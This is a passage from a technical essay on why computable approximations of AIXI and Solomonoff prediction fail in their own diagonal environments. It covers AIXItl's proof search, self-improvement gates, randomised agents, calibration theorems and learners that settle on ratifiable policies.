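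Meulemans and colleagues give another reason for doubt, which is that joint AIXI's policy is probably not lower semicomputable. If it isn't, the process that generates the combined record of actions and percepts may lie outside the agent's hypothesis class, even when the environment is lower semicomputable. Ordinary AIXI has this problem when it meets another agent like itself, but joint AIXI could have it even when alone, because its hypotheses must also account for its own behaviour.

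## What happens to computable approximations of AIXI

No program can compute AIXI's actions, so no computable environment can simulate AIXI and reward only the opposite action. But such a diagonal environment is computable for any deterministic program that always outputs an action, however closely the program imitates AIXI. Approximations differ in how long their diagonal environment's description is, how slowly that environment runs, and which of the approximation's limits excludes it from the model class.

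### How AIXItl chooses an action

AIXItl is Marcus Hutter's computable version of AIXI. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t computing steps per action. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) begins with a simpler agent, which uses a mixture of all environments that such programs can compute and plans by checking every possible future. With two buttons, two possible percepts and a horizon of ten steps, there are 2^10 × 2^10 futures, or about a million, and the agent must evaluate each of them with up to 2^l programs. Hutter found this agent unsatisfactory because it is guaranteed to match only rivals that also plan exhaustively, and an exhaustive searcher with a reasonable time limit plays chess very badly.

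AIXItl compares policies instead of environments. Each candidate is a program that outputs an action together with a rating, which is its own estimate of the reward it can expect from that point on. The ideal rating would be the program's value under AIXI's full mixture, but no program can compute that value in general. If AIXItl simply trusted the ratings, a useless program could win by always giving itself the maximum. AIXItl therefore accepts a program only with a proof that it never rates itself above its true value under the mixture. The algorithm works as follows:

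1. Write out every string of P bits and keep those that are valid proofs, in a fixed logical system, that some program never overrates itself.
2. Collect the programs that these proofs are about, and discard any longer than l bits.
3. At each time step, run every remaining program on the history. If a program has not answered after t steps, stop it and set its rating to 0.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest rating.

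Suppose that program A rates itself at 0.9 but has no proof, B has a proof but runs out of time, C rates itself at 0.4 and presses L, and D rates itself at 0.3 and presses R. AIXItl follows C and presses L. If D's true value is 0.8 but D can only establish 0.3, AIXItl misses the better choice.

Good ratings with proofs exist. The value of the best policy, before dividing by the probability of the history, can be approximated from below, so a program can run that approximation for a fixed time and report a rating that is never too high. With more time, such ratings come as close as desired to the best possible value.

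The first two steps happen only once and take time of order P² · 2^P. Each later action takes time of order t · 2^l. If l is 40 bits, the length of five typed characters, and t is a million, one action takes about 10^18 computing steps. The proof search usually takes far more computation, because a proof about a program tends to be much longer than the program. If P is 1,000 bits, the search has to check about 10^301 strings.

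Hutter proves that AIXItl's rating is always at least as high as that of any program within all three limits. The proof compares ratings under AIXI's mixture, so it does not guarantee that AIXItl earns more than those programs in every environment. Hutter also notes that some good programs may never justify a high rating, and that others may never overrate themselves but have no proof of this, or only one longer than P bits. Switching between programs can also cause trouble, just as a chess player who takes over halfway through a game may be unable to continue the previous player's strategy.

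### A short description and a very slow program

AIXItl always outputs an action and uses no randomness, so it earns nothing in its own diagonal environment. The program for that environment consists of some fixed code plus the numbers t, l and P. For t = 10^12, l = 1,000 and P = 10,000, these numbers take 40, 10 and 14 bits, plus a few more to mark where each one ends. Because the program is so short, AIXI's mixture gives this environment a much higher prior weight than it gives most environments. However, responding to each press takes the environment at least as long as the fastest way of finding AIXItl's choice, and the known algorithm needs about 2^1,000 × 10^12 steps, or 10^313.

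The opposite policy runs AIXItl and presses the other button, so it is as short and as slow as AIXItl. It satisfies the length limit if l is large enough to hold the fixed code and the three numbers. The length limit would exclude it only if the three numbers took more than about l bits to write down, for example if t had more than l binary digits with no pattern in them. The opposite policy fails the time limit, because it needs about t · 2^l steps per action and is allowed only t.

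A faster program might still press the rewarded buttons by chance. For example, AIXItl's presses could follow a simple rule for a while, such as strict alternation, and a candidate well within the limits could press the opposite buttons. But if that candidate ever had the highest rating, AIXItl would copy its action, and the environment would reward the other one.

If the simpler agent with a mixture of environments looks only one step ahead, one can prove that the time limit excludes its diagonal environment from its class. By the exclusion proof, if the class contained that environment, the agent would eventually expect more reward from the opposite button than from the one it chooses, which is a contradiction. The environment's description is short enough for the class, so it is excluded because no program of at most l bits can compute it within t steps.

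Raising t to just over 10^313 would let AIXItl run the old opposite policy. Each of its actions would then take about 10^614 steps to compute, and so would each press in its new diagonal environment. A larger l does not help either, because of Legg's complexity theorem. The length of AIXItl's program grows only with the logarithm of the three limits, and a program that short cannot learn every sequence of complexity up to l.

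Hutter's discussion of encryption gives a less contrived example of a simple task that requires slow computation. One can read a message encrypted with RSA by finding the two prime factors of a public number. The instructions are short, but following them takes extremely long when the number is large. An environment that rewards an agent for finding the factors is fast, because it can check an answer by multiplying, and only the successful policy is slow. AIXItl's diagonal environment is itself slow, and running it requires enough computing power to run AIXItl.

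### AIXItl inside the world it acts in

A physical AIXItl can also fail because other agents can inspect the machine it runs on. Nate Soares illustrated this with a game in Botworld, a simulated grid world in which the robots' computers are part of the world. A robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1, and another called Omega carries cargo worth $100. Omega will drop its cargo for Rob to collect only if it inspects the first eight registers of Rob's computer and finds a program that will drop Rob's cargo on the next turn and do nothing else.

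A small program written for the game passes this inspection and collects the $100. If Rob runs AIXItl, it never passes, no matter how many rounds it plays, because AIXItl controls only the register that holds its next action, and its own code occupies the registers that Omega inspects.

In a variant of the game, both players get 2 if they cooperate, but Rob can get 3 and leave Omega with 0 by working out an exploit. Omega measures the heat of Rob's computer and defects whenever it heats up, and then both get 1. If Rob runs AIXItl, his computer has to run an enormous collection of programs before every action, so it heats up even when AIXItl is going to cooperate.

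Unlike a diagonal environment, Omega responds to the code or the heat, which are not among AIXItl's actions. Two programs that act identically can therefore get different results, as in the extended environments described earlier.

Several people objected to the example. One suggestion was to connect AIXItl's output to its own code. Soares replied that the machine might then stop being AIXItl after the first step, so the theorems about AIXItl would no longer apply. Another proposal was to run AIXItl as a program on a virtual machine, let it choose a temporary program for the robot, and restore AIXItl from a backup afterwards. This would let AIXItl rewrite the robot's code, but the proposer conceded that Omega might object to the backup and that AIXItl would still not understand that it could die.

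Other critics blamed the link between AIXItl and the robot, since even a perfect agent would fail if its body could not turn right. They added that a human could not rewrite their own brain to pass such an inspection either. One critic noted that AIXItl had been proved superior only to programs with provable ratings, a weaker property than the one Soares had attacked. In the heat game, Rob could run hot in every round while usually cooperating, so Omega would learn nothing from the temperature.

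The criticism of the link correctly identifies where the failure occurs. But a physical AIXItl still does not outperform every program within its limits, because the small program in Soares's game runs on the same robot and wins.

### Evaluating programs with and without a time limit

AIXItl uses limits and proofs because no program can correctly evaluate all programs. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies this general problem for an AI agent that proposes changes to its own code. An automatic gate must eventually accept or reject every proposal. Ideally, it would accept every real improvement and nothing else.

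No computable gate can correctly decide in every case whether a proposed replacement improves on the current program, even under a very simple measure of quality. Suppose a program scores 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and scores 0 otherwise. The current program scores 0, and the proposed replacement runs the gate on its own code. If the gate accepts the replacement, the replacement outputs 0, so it is no improvement. If the gate rejects it, the replacement outputs 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement. The replacement runs the gate and makes its decision wrong, just as a diagonal environment simulates an agent's policy and rewards the opposite action.

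The problem remains even if the gate only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains one, because the program that generates the list can refer to the gate in the same way. A gate that tosses coins and is wrong at most a third of the time also fails. If it always halts, a program could run it on every possible sequence of tosses and take the more probable answer, which would give a perfect gate without randomness.

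The contradiction disappears if the score counts only what a program does within T steps and the gate evaluates a limited number of proposals. With T = 1,000 and 50 proposals, the gate may need 50,000 steps or more to simulate them all. A proposal that runs this gate cannot finish within 1,000 steps, so it scores 0 and rejecting it is correct. The opposite policy likewise exceeds AIXItl's time limit, because it has to run a program that itself runs every candidate.

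Moser and colleagues extend this result to agents that interact with an environment. They assume a fixed number of time steps, finitely many actions and observations, and computable probabilities and rewards that are exact fractions. They also limit the agent's computation at each step, substituting a default action if the agent runs out of time. The expected reward is then a finite sum that a program can compute exactly. With two possible observations and 20 steps, the sum has at most 2^20 terms, about a million.

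Under these assumptions, one can compute the reward any program receives in the diagonal environment of a policy π over those steps. If the time limit is long enough to run π, then π scores 0 and the opposite policy gets the maximum score. If the limit is too short, both programs repeat the default action, so the evaluation can't show that the opposite policy is better.

A time limit also distorts comparisons that involve no diagonal construction. Moser and colleagues describe an agent that solves ten tasks correctly but exceeds the limit on all of them, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes it fast on one task and wrong on another. After five updates its measured score has risen to 5, but the number of tasks it can solve at all has fallen from ten to five. A gate based on the measured score accepts every update. Occasional tests with a higher time limit would reveal the loss.

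A gate that requires a proof that each change is an improvement can avoid false approvals without limiting the running time of the programs it checks. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, rewrites its own code only when it has found such a proof. But any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements, because a fixed logical system can prove only some of them. AIXItl's proof requirement similarly excludes programs whose ratings are accurate but cannot be proved accurate.

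### Stopping an approximation in order to act

One can run a computation that approaches AIXI's choice and stop it when it is time to act, instead of setting fixed limits on programs. With geometric discounting, a nearly optimal version of AIXI is limit computable, so a program's guesses about the next action eventually settle on a good one. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes this convergence as extremely slow.

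One sensible rule is to run the program for at least ten rounds and stop once the guess has not changed during the second half of the run. Suppose the guess changes at rounds 3, 7 and 30 and then stays the same. The rule stops at round 14 because the guess has not changed since round 7, and the agent acts on a guess that would have changed at round 30. The rule always stops because the guesses always settle. The approximation and the rule together therefore form a deterministic program that always outputs an action, so it has a computable diagonal environment.

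As in Sterkenburg's argument about predictors, the same is true of any other computable rule that always stops, such as computing for longer when more reward seems to be at stake or doubling the computing time at every step. The diagonal environment copies the rule along with the rest of the agent and takes just as long.

Every computable stopping rule stops too early on some histories. If a rule always allowed enough rounds for the guess to become nearly optimal, following it would give a computable, nearly optimal version of AIXI, which cannot exist.

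In its own diagonal environment, a computable approximation of AIXI makes infinitely many presses that AIXI would not make. Suppose instead that from some step on, AIXI would have made the same presses. By the exclusion proof, the accumulating zero rewards would eventually make AIXI press something else, so there is no such step. The approximation can still be excellent in other environments.

If an operator interrupts the computation by hand, the action depends on the operator as well as the program, so simulating the program alone may not reproduce it. But if the deadline arrives as an observation, it is part of the history, and the environment can stop its copy of the agent at the same point.

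### Approximations that never come to agree

Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of reference computer. On most familiar computers, a program that prints only 0s is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then only 1s, but one can design a computer on which it is longer. After ten 0s, the two computers' priors may make opposite predictions. The usual defence is that the choice makes no difference in the long run. Any two Solomonoff priors give positive probability to the same events, so their forecasts almost certainly converge with enough data.

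Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that this defence conflicts with the usual reply to the objection that Solomonoff's prior is incomputable, which is to use a computable approximation. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to its own diagonal sequence. Another approximation may give that sequence positive probability, in which case the two may never agree.

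Consider two priors, both much cruder than any serious approximation. One gives probability 1 to the data coming from a fair coin. The other gives probability 1/2 to a fair coin and 1/2 to an endless run of 0s. After ten 0s, the coin-only prior still gives the next 0 a probability of 0.5, while the mixed prior gives it about 0.9995. If the 0s continue, the probability that they will never end approaches 1 under the mixed prior and stays at zero under the coin-only prior. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that generalises the example. If one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as both are updated on the same data.

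One could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. But each approximation rules out at least one computable sequence, so all of them would miss that sequence, and Solomonoff's prior was supposed to miss none. Another reply is that a person could hold Solomonoff's prior as their real belief and use the computable version only for calculation, but Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold an incomputable prior. Whether it can doesn't affect the diagonal argument for agents, because the environment responds only to the agent's actions, and if a program calculates those actions, the environment can copy that program.

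Sterkenburg adds that calling something an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor is barely informative. For any computable predictor, one can choose a reference computer and a set of limits that make it count as an approximation. The theory gives no guidance on which patterns the predictor learns quickly and which it misses, which is what matters in practice.

### Neural networks trained on the output of random programs

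Recent work has tried to approximate Solomonoff's predictor by training rather than by search. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on the output of universal Turing machines running programs of limited length and running time. To predict such data well, a network has to infer from the bits so far what kind of program is producing them. Grau-Moya and colleagues concluded that such data can teach networks general prediction strategies. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (Young and Witbrock, 2024) similarly compares Solomonoff induction with transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

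Putnam's construction applies to any trained network that has fixed weights and computes its probabilities deterministically. The computer stores these probabilities as exact fractions, so we can easily tell which bit the network assigns the lower probability.

If the network reads only the last C bits, the sequence that defeats it must eventually repeat, because there are only 2^C different inputs. For example, a predictor that guesses the majority of the last three bits, starting from 000, is wrong at every step of 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on. When C is large, the repeating part may be too long for anyone to see it repeat.

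The description of a network's diagonal sequence can be much shorter than the network's weights, which may fill many gigabytes. If the training data came from a program and the training run is reproducible, the training script and its random seeds determine every weight. A program can then print the sequence by training the network and running it. Like AIXItl's diagonal environment, the sequence has a short description but takes a great deal of computation to produce. For a network trained on human writing, the description may also need to include the training text.

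*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) calculates how much prediction error increases when a predictor only approximates the ideal mixture. The gap between the two, η, is the predictor's average extra log loss, in bits, on data drawn from the mixture. The extra prediction error is at most of order η when averaged over all environments by their prior weights, but it can be of order η/w in a single environment with weight w.

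The proof spoils a predictor's output after an opening string to which the mixture assigns very low probability. Suppose this probability is 2^(−20), about one in a million, and replace the next 10,485 predictions along one particular sequence with fifty-fifty guesses. Averaged over the mixture, this adds at most 0.01 bits of loss. But in an environment that always produces that sequence, all 10,485 predictions are now useless. A network can therefore have an almost perfect average score and still fail badly in a rare environment.

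The guarantee for a single environment requires the gap to stay below η for any length of data. No computable predictor can meet this condition for a mixture that contains every computable sequence. If the predictor's diagonal sequence has weight w in the mixture, the mixture assigns the sequence's first n bits a probability of at least w, while the predictor assigns them at most 2^(−n). This sequence alone makes the gap at least w · n − 1 bits, which grows without limit as n increases.

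This growth has no practical importance when w is tiny. If the shortest description of the sequence is 10,000 bits long, w is roughly 2^(−10,000), and the bound is uninformative until n is about 2^10,000. Putnam's argument therefore does not rule out a network that is very close to the ideal mixture on average over any realistic amount of data.

### MC-AIXI-CTW and its random numbers

The best-known working approximation of AIXI is MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011. It replaces AIXI's mixture over all programs with a mixture over prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from the last few bits of the agent's history. It learned to play several small games without being told the rules, including tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the game.

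A suffix tree might give the next bit a probability of 0.9 of being 1 if the record ends in 1, 0.5 if it ends in 10, and 0.2 if it ends in 00. This tree has depth 2 because its forecasts depend on at most the last two bits. There are 5 trees of depth at most 2, and 458,330 of depth at most 5. Context tree weighting, the CTW in the agent's name, averages the forecasts of all of them exactly, while updating only a few numbers for each new bit. It learns the probabilities at the ends of the branches by counting, much as the greedy learner did for its two buttons.

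The diagonal environment of such an agent is not in this class. Suppose that the trees use at most the last 20 bits. In one record, button 0 has been rewarded a thousand times and button 1 never. In another, the reverse is true, but the last 20 bits are the same. The agent's counts cover the whole record, so it will normally press 0 after the first record and 1 after the second. Its diagonal environment then rewards button 1 in the first case and button 0 in the second, but a tree limited to the last 20 bits must give the same forecast in both. Deeper trees would distinguish these two records, but the agent's counts would still depend on bits further back.

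In its diagonal environment, the agent fails the same way as the greedy learner. After 99 zeros at the end of one branch, the counting rule estimates the chance of a reward there at 0.5/100, or 0.005, so the agent switches to presses it has tried less often in that context.

The diagonal argument assumes that the environment can reproduce the agent's choices. Whether it can depends on where the agent gets its random numbers. MC-AIXI-CTW plans by Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates many possible futures by drawing random percepts from its mixture, then takes the action with the best average result. It samples futures because checking all of them would take far too long.

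On an ordinary computer, the random numbers usually come from a deterministic formula that starts from a seed. If the seed is fixed and the planner always runs the same number of simulations, the agent is a deterministic program. Its diagonal environment then also stores the seed, generates the same numbers and denies the agent every reward. If the seed comes from electronic noise, the environment's copy of the agent may have a different seed and choose a different button. The environment can then calculate the probability of each press, but it can't predict which button the agent will press.

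## What changes when the agent randomises

An agent that tosses a coin before each button press has no single next action for an environment to copy. This helps only if the environment has access to the agent's probabilities but not to the result of the toss or the seed of a generator that imitates tosses. Even then, some environment with two buttons limits the agent to half the available reward.

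### Visible coins and recoverable seeds

Suppose a box lights a red or a green lamp at random before each press, and an agent presses 0 on red and 1 on green. The agent's policy is a deterministic function of the history, even though its presses look like fair coin tosses, because the history includes the lamp's colour. The diagonal environment therefore works against it unchanged, by rewarding 1 on red and 0 on green. The agent never earns a reward, while the opposite policy earns one on every press.

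Forecasters have the same problem. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) uses the word "leaky" for forecasts that become public before someone decides whether the event will happen. When forecasts are leaky, the earlier rule, under which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, defeats any forecaster. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* notes that drawing the forecast at random makes no difference if the opponent responds to the forecast actually drawn.

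If an agent uses a pseudorandom generator and the environment stores its seed, the original argument applies, as it did to MC-AIXI-CTW with a fixed seed.

Even if the agent's seed is secret, the environment can limit how many rewards the agent earns. A 32-bit seed, for example, has about 4.3 billion possible values. The environment can run a copy of the agent for every seed consistent with the presses so far, find the button that most copies choose (0 in a tie), and reward only the other one. Whenever the agent earns a reward, it has pressed a button that at most half of the copies chose, which rules out at least half of the remaining seeds. After 32 rewards only the true seed can be left, and the agent never earns another. A policy that does the same calculation can find the rewarded button and press it at every step.

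This environment is computable, but with a 256-bit seed, no physical computer could run it. In practice, then, a good pseudorandom generator with a long secret seed should do as well as a real coin. Bell and colleagues think this is the realistic case for AI systems, which can at least act pseudorandomly, even if someone with their source code can predict the probabilities.

### Two environments that use only the probabilities

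The result of an agent's private coin flip is not part of the history, so no environment can respond to it. An environment can still store the agent's policy π and calculate π(a | h), the probability that π takes action a after history h. It can use these probabilities in two ways.

The threshold environment rewards whichever button π is less likely to press, and button 1 in a tie:

r = 1 if a = m(h), otherwise r = 0

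where m(h) = 1 if π(1 | h) ≤ 1/2, and m(h) = 0 otherwise.

The proportional environment rewards each button according to how unlikely π is to press it:

r = 1 − π(a | h)

If π is deterministic, both of these are the diagonal environment μ_π. Running the stored program in μ_π with its own fresh coin tosses also gives the proportional environment. The copy's press then differs from the agent's press a with probability 1 − π(a | h), so the expected reward is the same.

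In π's own threshold environment, its expected reward at each step is the smaller of its two action probabilities, which is at most 1/2. In π's own proportional environment, the expected reward at each step is 1 − π(0 | h)² − π(1 | h)², which is also at most 1/2. The table gives the expected reward per step for two stored policies, one that presses 0 with probability 0.7 and 1 with probability 0.3, and one that tosses a fair coin.

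| Policy that acts | Threshold, 0.7/0.3 stored | Proportional, 0.7/0.3 stored | Threshold, fair coin stored | Proportional, fair coin stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.7/0.3 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Fair coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.50 |

The 0.7/0.3 policy does badly in both of its own environments, because always pressing 1 would earn 0.70 more in one and 0.28 more in the other. The fair coin also misses half the reward in its own threshold environment, but in its own proportional environment every policy earns 0.50, so no policy does better than the coin.

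A fair coin earns 0.50 in every column, and would do the same in any deterministic two-button agent's diagonal environment, because exactly one button gives a reward at each step. It is still a poor general policy, because it earns only 0.50 from a box where button 1 is always rewarded. With more buttons, the rewards in the two environments differ more. If π chooses among ten buttons with equal probability, it earns 0.1 where only one least likely button is rewarded and 0.9 in the proportional environment.

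The threshold environment extends Lattimore and Hutter's negative result to computable agents that toss coins. As in the argument against predictors, the environment can use estimates of π's probabilities. Estimates accurate to within 0.01 are enough to hold π's value to at most 0.51 after every history, while another computable policy has value 1. Legg remarks that making a predictor probabilistic does not avoid the problem. He also extends the complexity bound to computable reinforcement learners, arguing that an agent has to predict its rewards to choose well.

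### The jump at one half

Suppose π changes from pressing each button with probability 0.5 to pressing button 0 with probability 0.499 and button 1 with probability 0.501. The threshold environment moves its whole reward from button 1 to button 0. The proportional environment changes its rewards only slightly, from 0.5 for each button to 0.501 for button 0 and 0.499 for button 1.

An environment needs very precise values for the agent's action probabilities to respond so sharply. Bell and colleagues point out that extracting these may not be feasible even from the agent's source code, but that an environment can always estimate them by sampling, which makes the rewards depend continuously on the policy. For example, an environment could run 101 copies of π with independent randomness and reward the button that fewer of them press. Against the 0.7/0.3 policy, it rewards button 1 almost every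 time, much like the threshold environment. Against the 0.499/0.501 policy, it rewards button 0 only about 51% of the time, so that policy does almost as well as the best one.

The jump also matters in an extended environment, which uses the probabilities of whichever agent is acting. In the proportional version, an agent that tosses a fair coin has no reason to change, since both buttons give a reward of 0.5. In the threshold version, the agent always has a reason to change its probabilities. If it tosses a fair coin, only button 1 gives a reward, so it has a reason to press button 1 more often. Once it presses button 1 more than half the time, only button 0 gives a reward.

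### Why a Bayes-optimal agent has no use for a coin

A Bayes-optimal agent's hypotheses are ordinary environments, in which the reward depends on the button pressed and not on how likely the agent was to press it. Under the agent's mixture, the value of a randomised choice is therefore the weighted average of the buttons' values. Mixing in a worse button lowers the value, as in the first section's example, and mixing buttons that are exactly tied leaves it unchanged. Because randomising never beats choosing the best button, *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* considers only deterministic policies.

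Suspecting a diagonal environment doesn't give an agent a reason to randomise. An agent that assigns some probability to a threshold environment treats the stored policy as fixed, so its best response to that hypothesis is to work out which button is rewarded and press it every time.

### What becomes of the exclusion proof

The proof that a Bayes-optimal agent gives its own diagonal environment no prior weight relies on the agent earning exactly zero reward there, so the proof does not carry over unchanged to agents that randomise.

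Suppose π's class contains π's threshold environment with prior weight w. Its posterior weight still never falls below w, because the environment assigns probability 1 to every reward that occurs. The policy that always presses the paying button still has value at least equal to that posterior weight. But π's own value can now stay as high as 1/2 instead of tending to 0, so a contradiction arises only if the posterior weight rises above 1/2.

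The gap would close if π kept exploring, always giving each button at least some fixed probability δ, such as 0.01. The earlier coin-tossing argument would then apply to π itself, because π would have at least a δ^m chance of making the next m presses exactly as the better policy would. The mixture's forecasts for those presses must therefore become accurate. The better policy's expected value approaches 1, while π's ends up at 1/2 or less. So π can't be optimal, or even ε-optimal for any ε below 1/2, unless its threshold environment has zero weight.

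Exploration would have helped the earlier agent that gave a weight of 0.001 to a box in which button 1 always pays, and pressed 0 forever. If it pressed 1 with probability 0.01 at each step, it would find the reward after about 100 steps on average. It would then be certain which box it had, but if it kept pressing 1 with probability 0.01, it would earn an average of 0.01 per step instead of the 1 per step it could get by always pressing 1.

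The argument doesn't need the exploration assumption if the agent is exactly optimal. Wherever such an agent randomises, the buttons it might press are equally good. A second agent that always presses the first agent's more likely button, and 0 when they are equally likely, is therefore optimal for the same mixture. It is deterministic, and its diagonal environment is the first agent's threshold environment, so the original theorem excludes it. The assumption matters for agents that are only nearly optimal on the histories they produce, which includes most agents that explore, since trying a button that looks worse lowers expected reward.

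There is no such theorem for the proportional environment. Suppose an agent's only hypothesis is that either button pays 1 with probability 1/2. Tossing a fair coin is then optimal, and the hypothesis exactly describes this agent's proportional environment, in the version that runs a copy with fresh tosses. This depends on the two buttons having equal expected reward. If the agent also gives a weight of 0.01 to a box in which only button 1 pays, button 1 is worth 0.505 at the first step and button 0 is worth 0.495. The optimal agent then stops tossing the coin, and the original hypothesis no longer describes its proportional environment.

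### Forecasts that hide their last digit

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who may randomise can achieve calibration, bringing its forecasts arbitrarily close to the observed frequencies, whatever the data. This holds even if the opponent knows the forecaster's method and everything that has happened so far. In the usual model, which Gupta and Ramdas (2022) describe in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, the opponent can observe everything except the forecaster's randomisation.

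In a later proof, Vladimir Vovk and Glenn Shafer treat each day as a game between the forecaster and the weather, with a sceptic who bets against the forecasts. If the forecaster knew the probability q of rain, it could announce q, and the sceptic's expected gain would be zero. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of play does not matter if both sides may randomise. So even without knowing q, the forecaster can choose its forecast at random in a way that keeps the sceptic's expected gain close to zero whether or not it rains. If the sceptic's bets are designed to make money from any lasting calibration error, a forecaster who keeps the sceptic from getting rich must be calibrated.

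The forecaster needs very little randomness. The method in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* chooses randomly between two forecasts that are very close together, so randomising hides only the last digit of the forecast from the environment.

Suppose a forecaster may say only 49% or 51%, and that it rains unless 51% is the more likely forecast. If the forecaster doesn't randomise, it rains on every day with a 49% forecast and on no day with a 51% forecast. Now suppose the forecaster says 51% with probability 0.501 on odd days and 0.499 on even days, and otherwise says 49%. Odd days are then dry and even days are wet. In the long run, it rains on 49.9% of the days with a 51% forecast and on 50.1% of the days with a 49% forecast. Each forecast differs from the frequency of rain by 1.1 percentage points, compared with about 50 without randomising. This schedule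 works only against this opponent, whereas Foster and Vohra's forecaster adapts to any opponent.

The opponent in this example comes from V'yugin's *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) and is the threshold environment adapted to forecasting. V'yugin proves that it can always force some error if the possible forecasts stay at least a fixed distance Δ apart. For either the forecasts above 1/2 or the remaining ones, the total error divided by the number of all days will keep returning to about Δ/4 or more. In the example Δ is 0.02, so the bound is 0.005, and the forecaster's error of 0.0055 is nearly as small as possible. To remove the error entirely, the forecaster has to keep increasing the precision of its forecasts. Even calibration to within a fixed tolerance takes time. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T days, which Gupta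 and Ramdas prove is the best possible rate in general, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many days.

Foster and Vohra's success is consistent with Legg's remark, because calibration is a much weaker achievement than prediction. A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated on alternating rainy and dry days, but an agent that uses those forecasts to bet on rain does no better than it would by flipping a coin.

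### One random generator against every computable forecaster

Each opponent so far responds to one particular forecaster. V'yugin's *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) constructs a single program, with access to coin tosses, that defeats every computable forecaster, including those that randomise. With probability as close to 1 as desired, the program prints an infinite sequence such that, for every computable forecaster that gives an answer at each point of the sequence, some computable rule picks out bits on which the forecasts are miscalibrated. Infinitely often, the total error on those bits is at least 1/16 of the length of the sequence so far.

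V'yugin's generator tosses coins most of the time, but coin tosses alone would not make every forecaster miscalibrated, since one who always says 50% would be calibrated on them. The generator therefore also searches for long continuations in which many bits go against a given forecasting program. The probability that it jumps to such a continuation starts small and grows each time it finds one and does not jump. It does this for every forecasting program.

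Foster and Vohra's theorem still holds because it only requires the forecaster to be calibrated on groups of days picked out by the forecast itself, such as all the days with a forecast near 30%. Later forecasters can also be calibrated on the days selected by each rule in any given list, where the rules use the past weather. V'yugin's result implies that no computable forecaster can do this for every computable rule of that kind.

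The generator's searches may never end, so its output can stop, and its probabilities form a lower semicomputable semimeasure. This semimeasure therefore belongs to the class that Solomonoff's predictor averages over. Schervish objected that nature might produce sequences on which every computable forecaster fails. An ordinary computer with a source of random bits can produce such sequences with high probability by running this generator.

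### When learners settle on a policy

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, ordinary algorithms that estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. They examine what these learners do when rewards depend on the learner's current action probabilities. This is the case for a learner in its own proportional environment, because the stored copy always has the same probabilities as the learner.

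Their main result is that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, provided its estimates become accurate. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is a best action, given that the agent follows that policy. If the policy weren't ratifiable, the learner would eventually find a better action and move towards it. A ratifiable policy exists whenever the rewards change continuously with the policy. The extended threshold environment, whose rewards jump at one half, has none.

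In Death in Damascus, the proportional environment with survival worth 10, tossing a fair coin is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one, with an expected reward of 5. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate except for occasional random exploration, so it never tosses a fair coin and cannot settle on a policy. It may still visit each city half the time in the long run, but if it explores 1% of the time, its expected reward is only about 0.2, because each day Death can predict where it will almost certainly be.

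A softmax learner chooses each action with a probability that rises smoothly with the action's estimated value. A "temperature" that falls over time controls how strongly the learner favours actions with higher estimates. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo still pays 5. The best policy in this version is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, which gives each city an expected payoff of 6.67. In simulations, the learner reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

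A ratifiable policy is not necessarily a good one. In one version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes one box gets a reward of 10, and an agent that always takes both gets 5. But whatever the predictor expects, taking both boxes gives 5 more than taking one, so always taking both is the only ratifiable policy. A learner that keeps exploring can settle only on that policy, which gets half the reward of always taking one box.

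Some learners never settle even though a ratifiable policy exists. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which equal probabilities are the only ratifiable policy, but a softmax learner close to that policy tends to move away from it. They prove that its probabilities almost surely never converge. They suspect the same happens in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, when the reward is 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. In their simulations of that game, an ε-greedy learner kept switching between the three moves, in cycles that grew longer over time.

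These failures arise because the learners assign a value to each action, but the reward depends on the whole policy. Aryal and colleagues tested an agent that compares policies instead, including randomised ones, and it acted optimally in both versions of Death in Damascus. It also took one box in Newcomb's problem whenever the predictor was accurate enough to make that worthwhile. However, the agent knew the complete reward structure in advance, so it didn't have to learn anything.

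## The same obstacle between players, and how reflective oracles remove it

In matching pennies, two players each choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The first gets a reward of 1 if the choices match, and the second gets it if they differ. If the first player follows a deterministic program π and the second has a copy of it, the second can run the copy on the record of play before each round and choose the opposite of its output. The first player can then win a round only by departing from π, so the game and this opponent together form the diagonal environment μ_π.

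The second player creates this diagonal environment out of ordinary self-interest, because choosing the opposite action is its best response to π. Lattimore and Hutter thought learning agents could be this adversarial, and a rational opponent in this game is a clear example.

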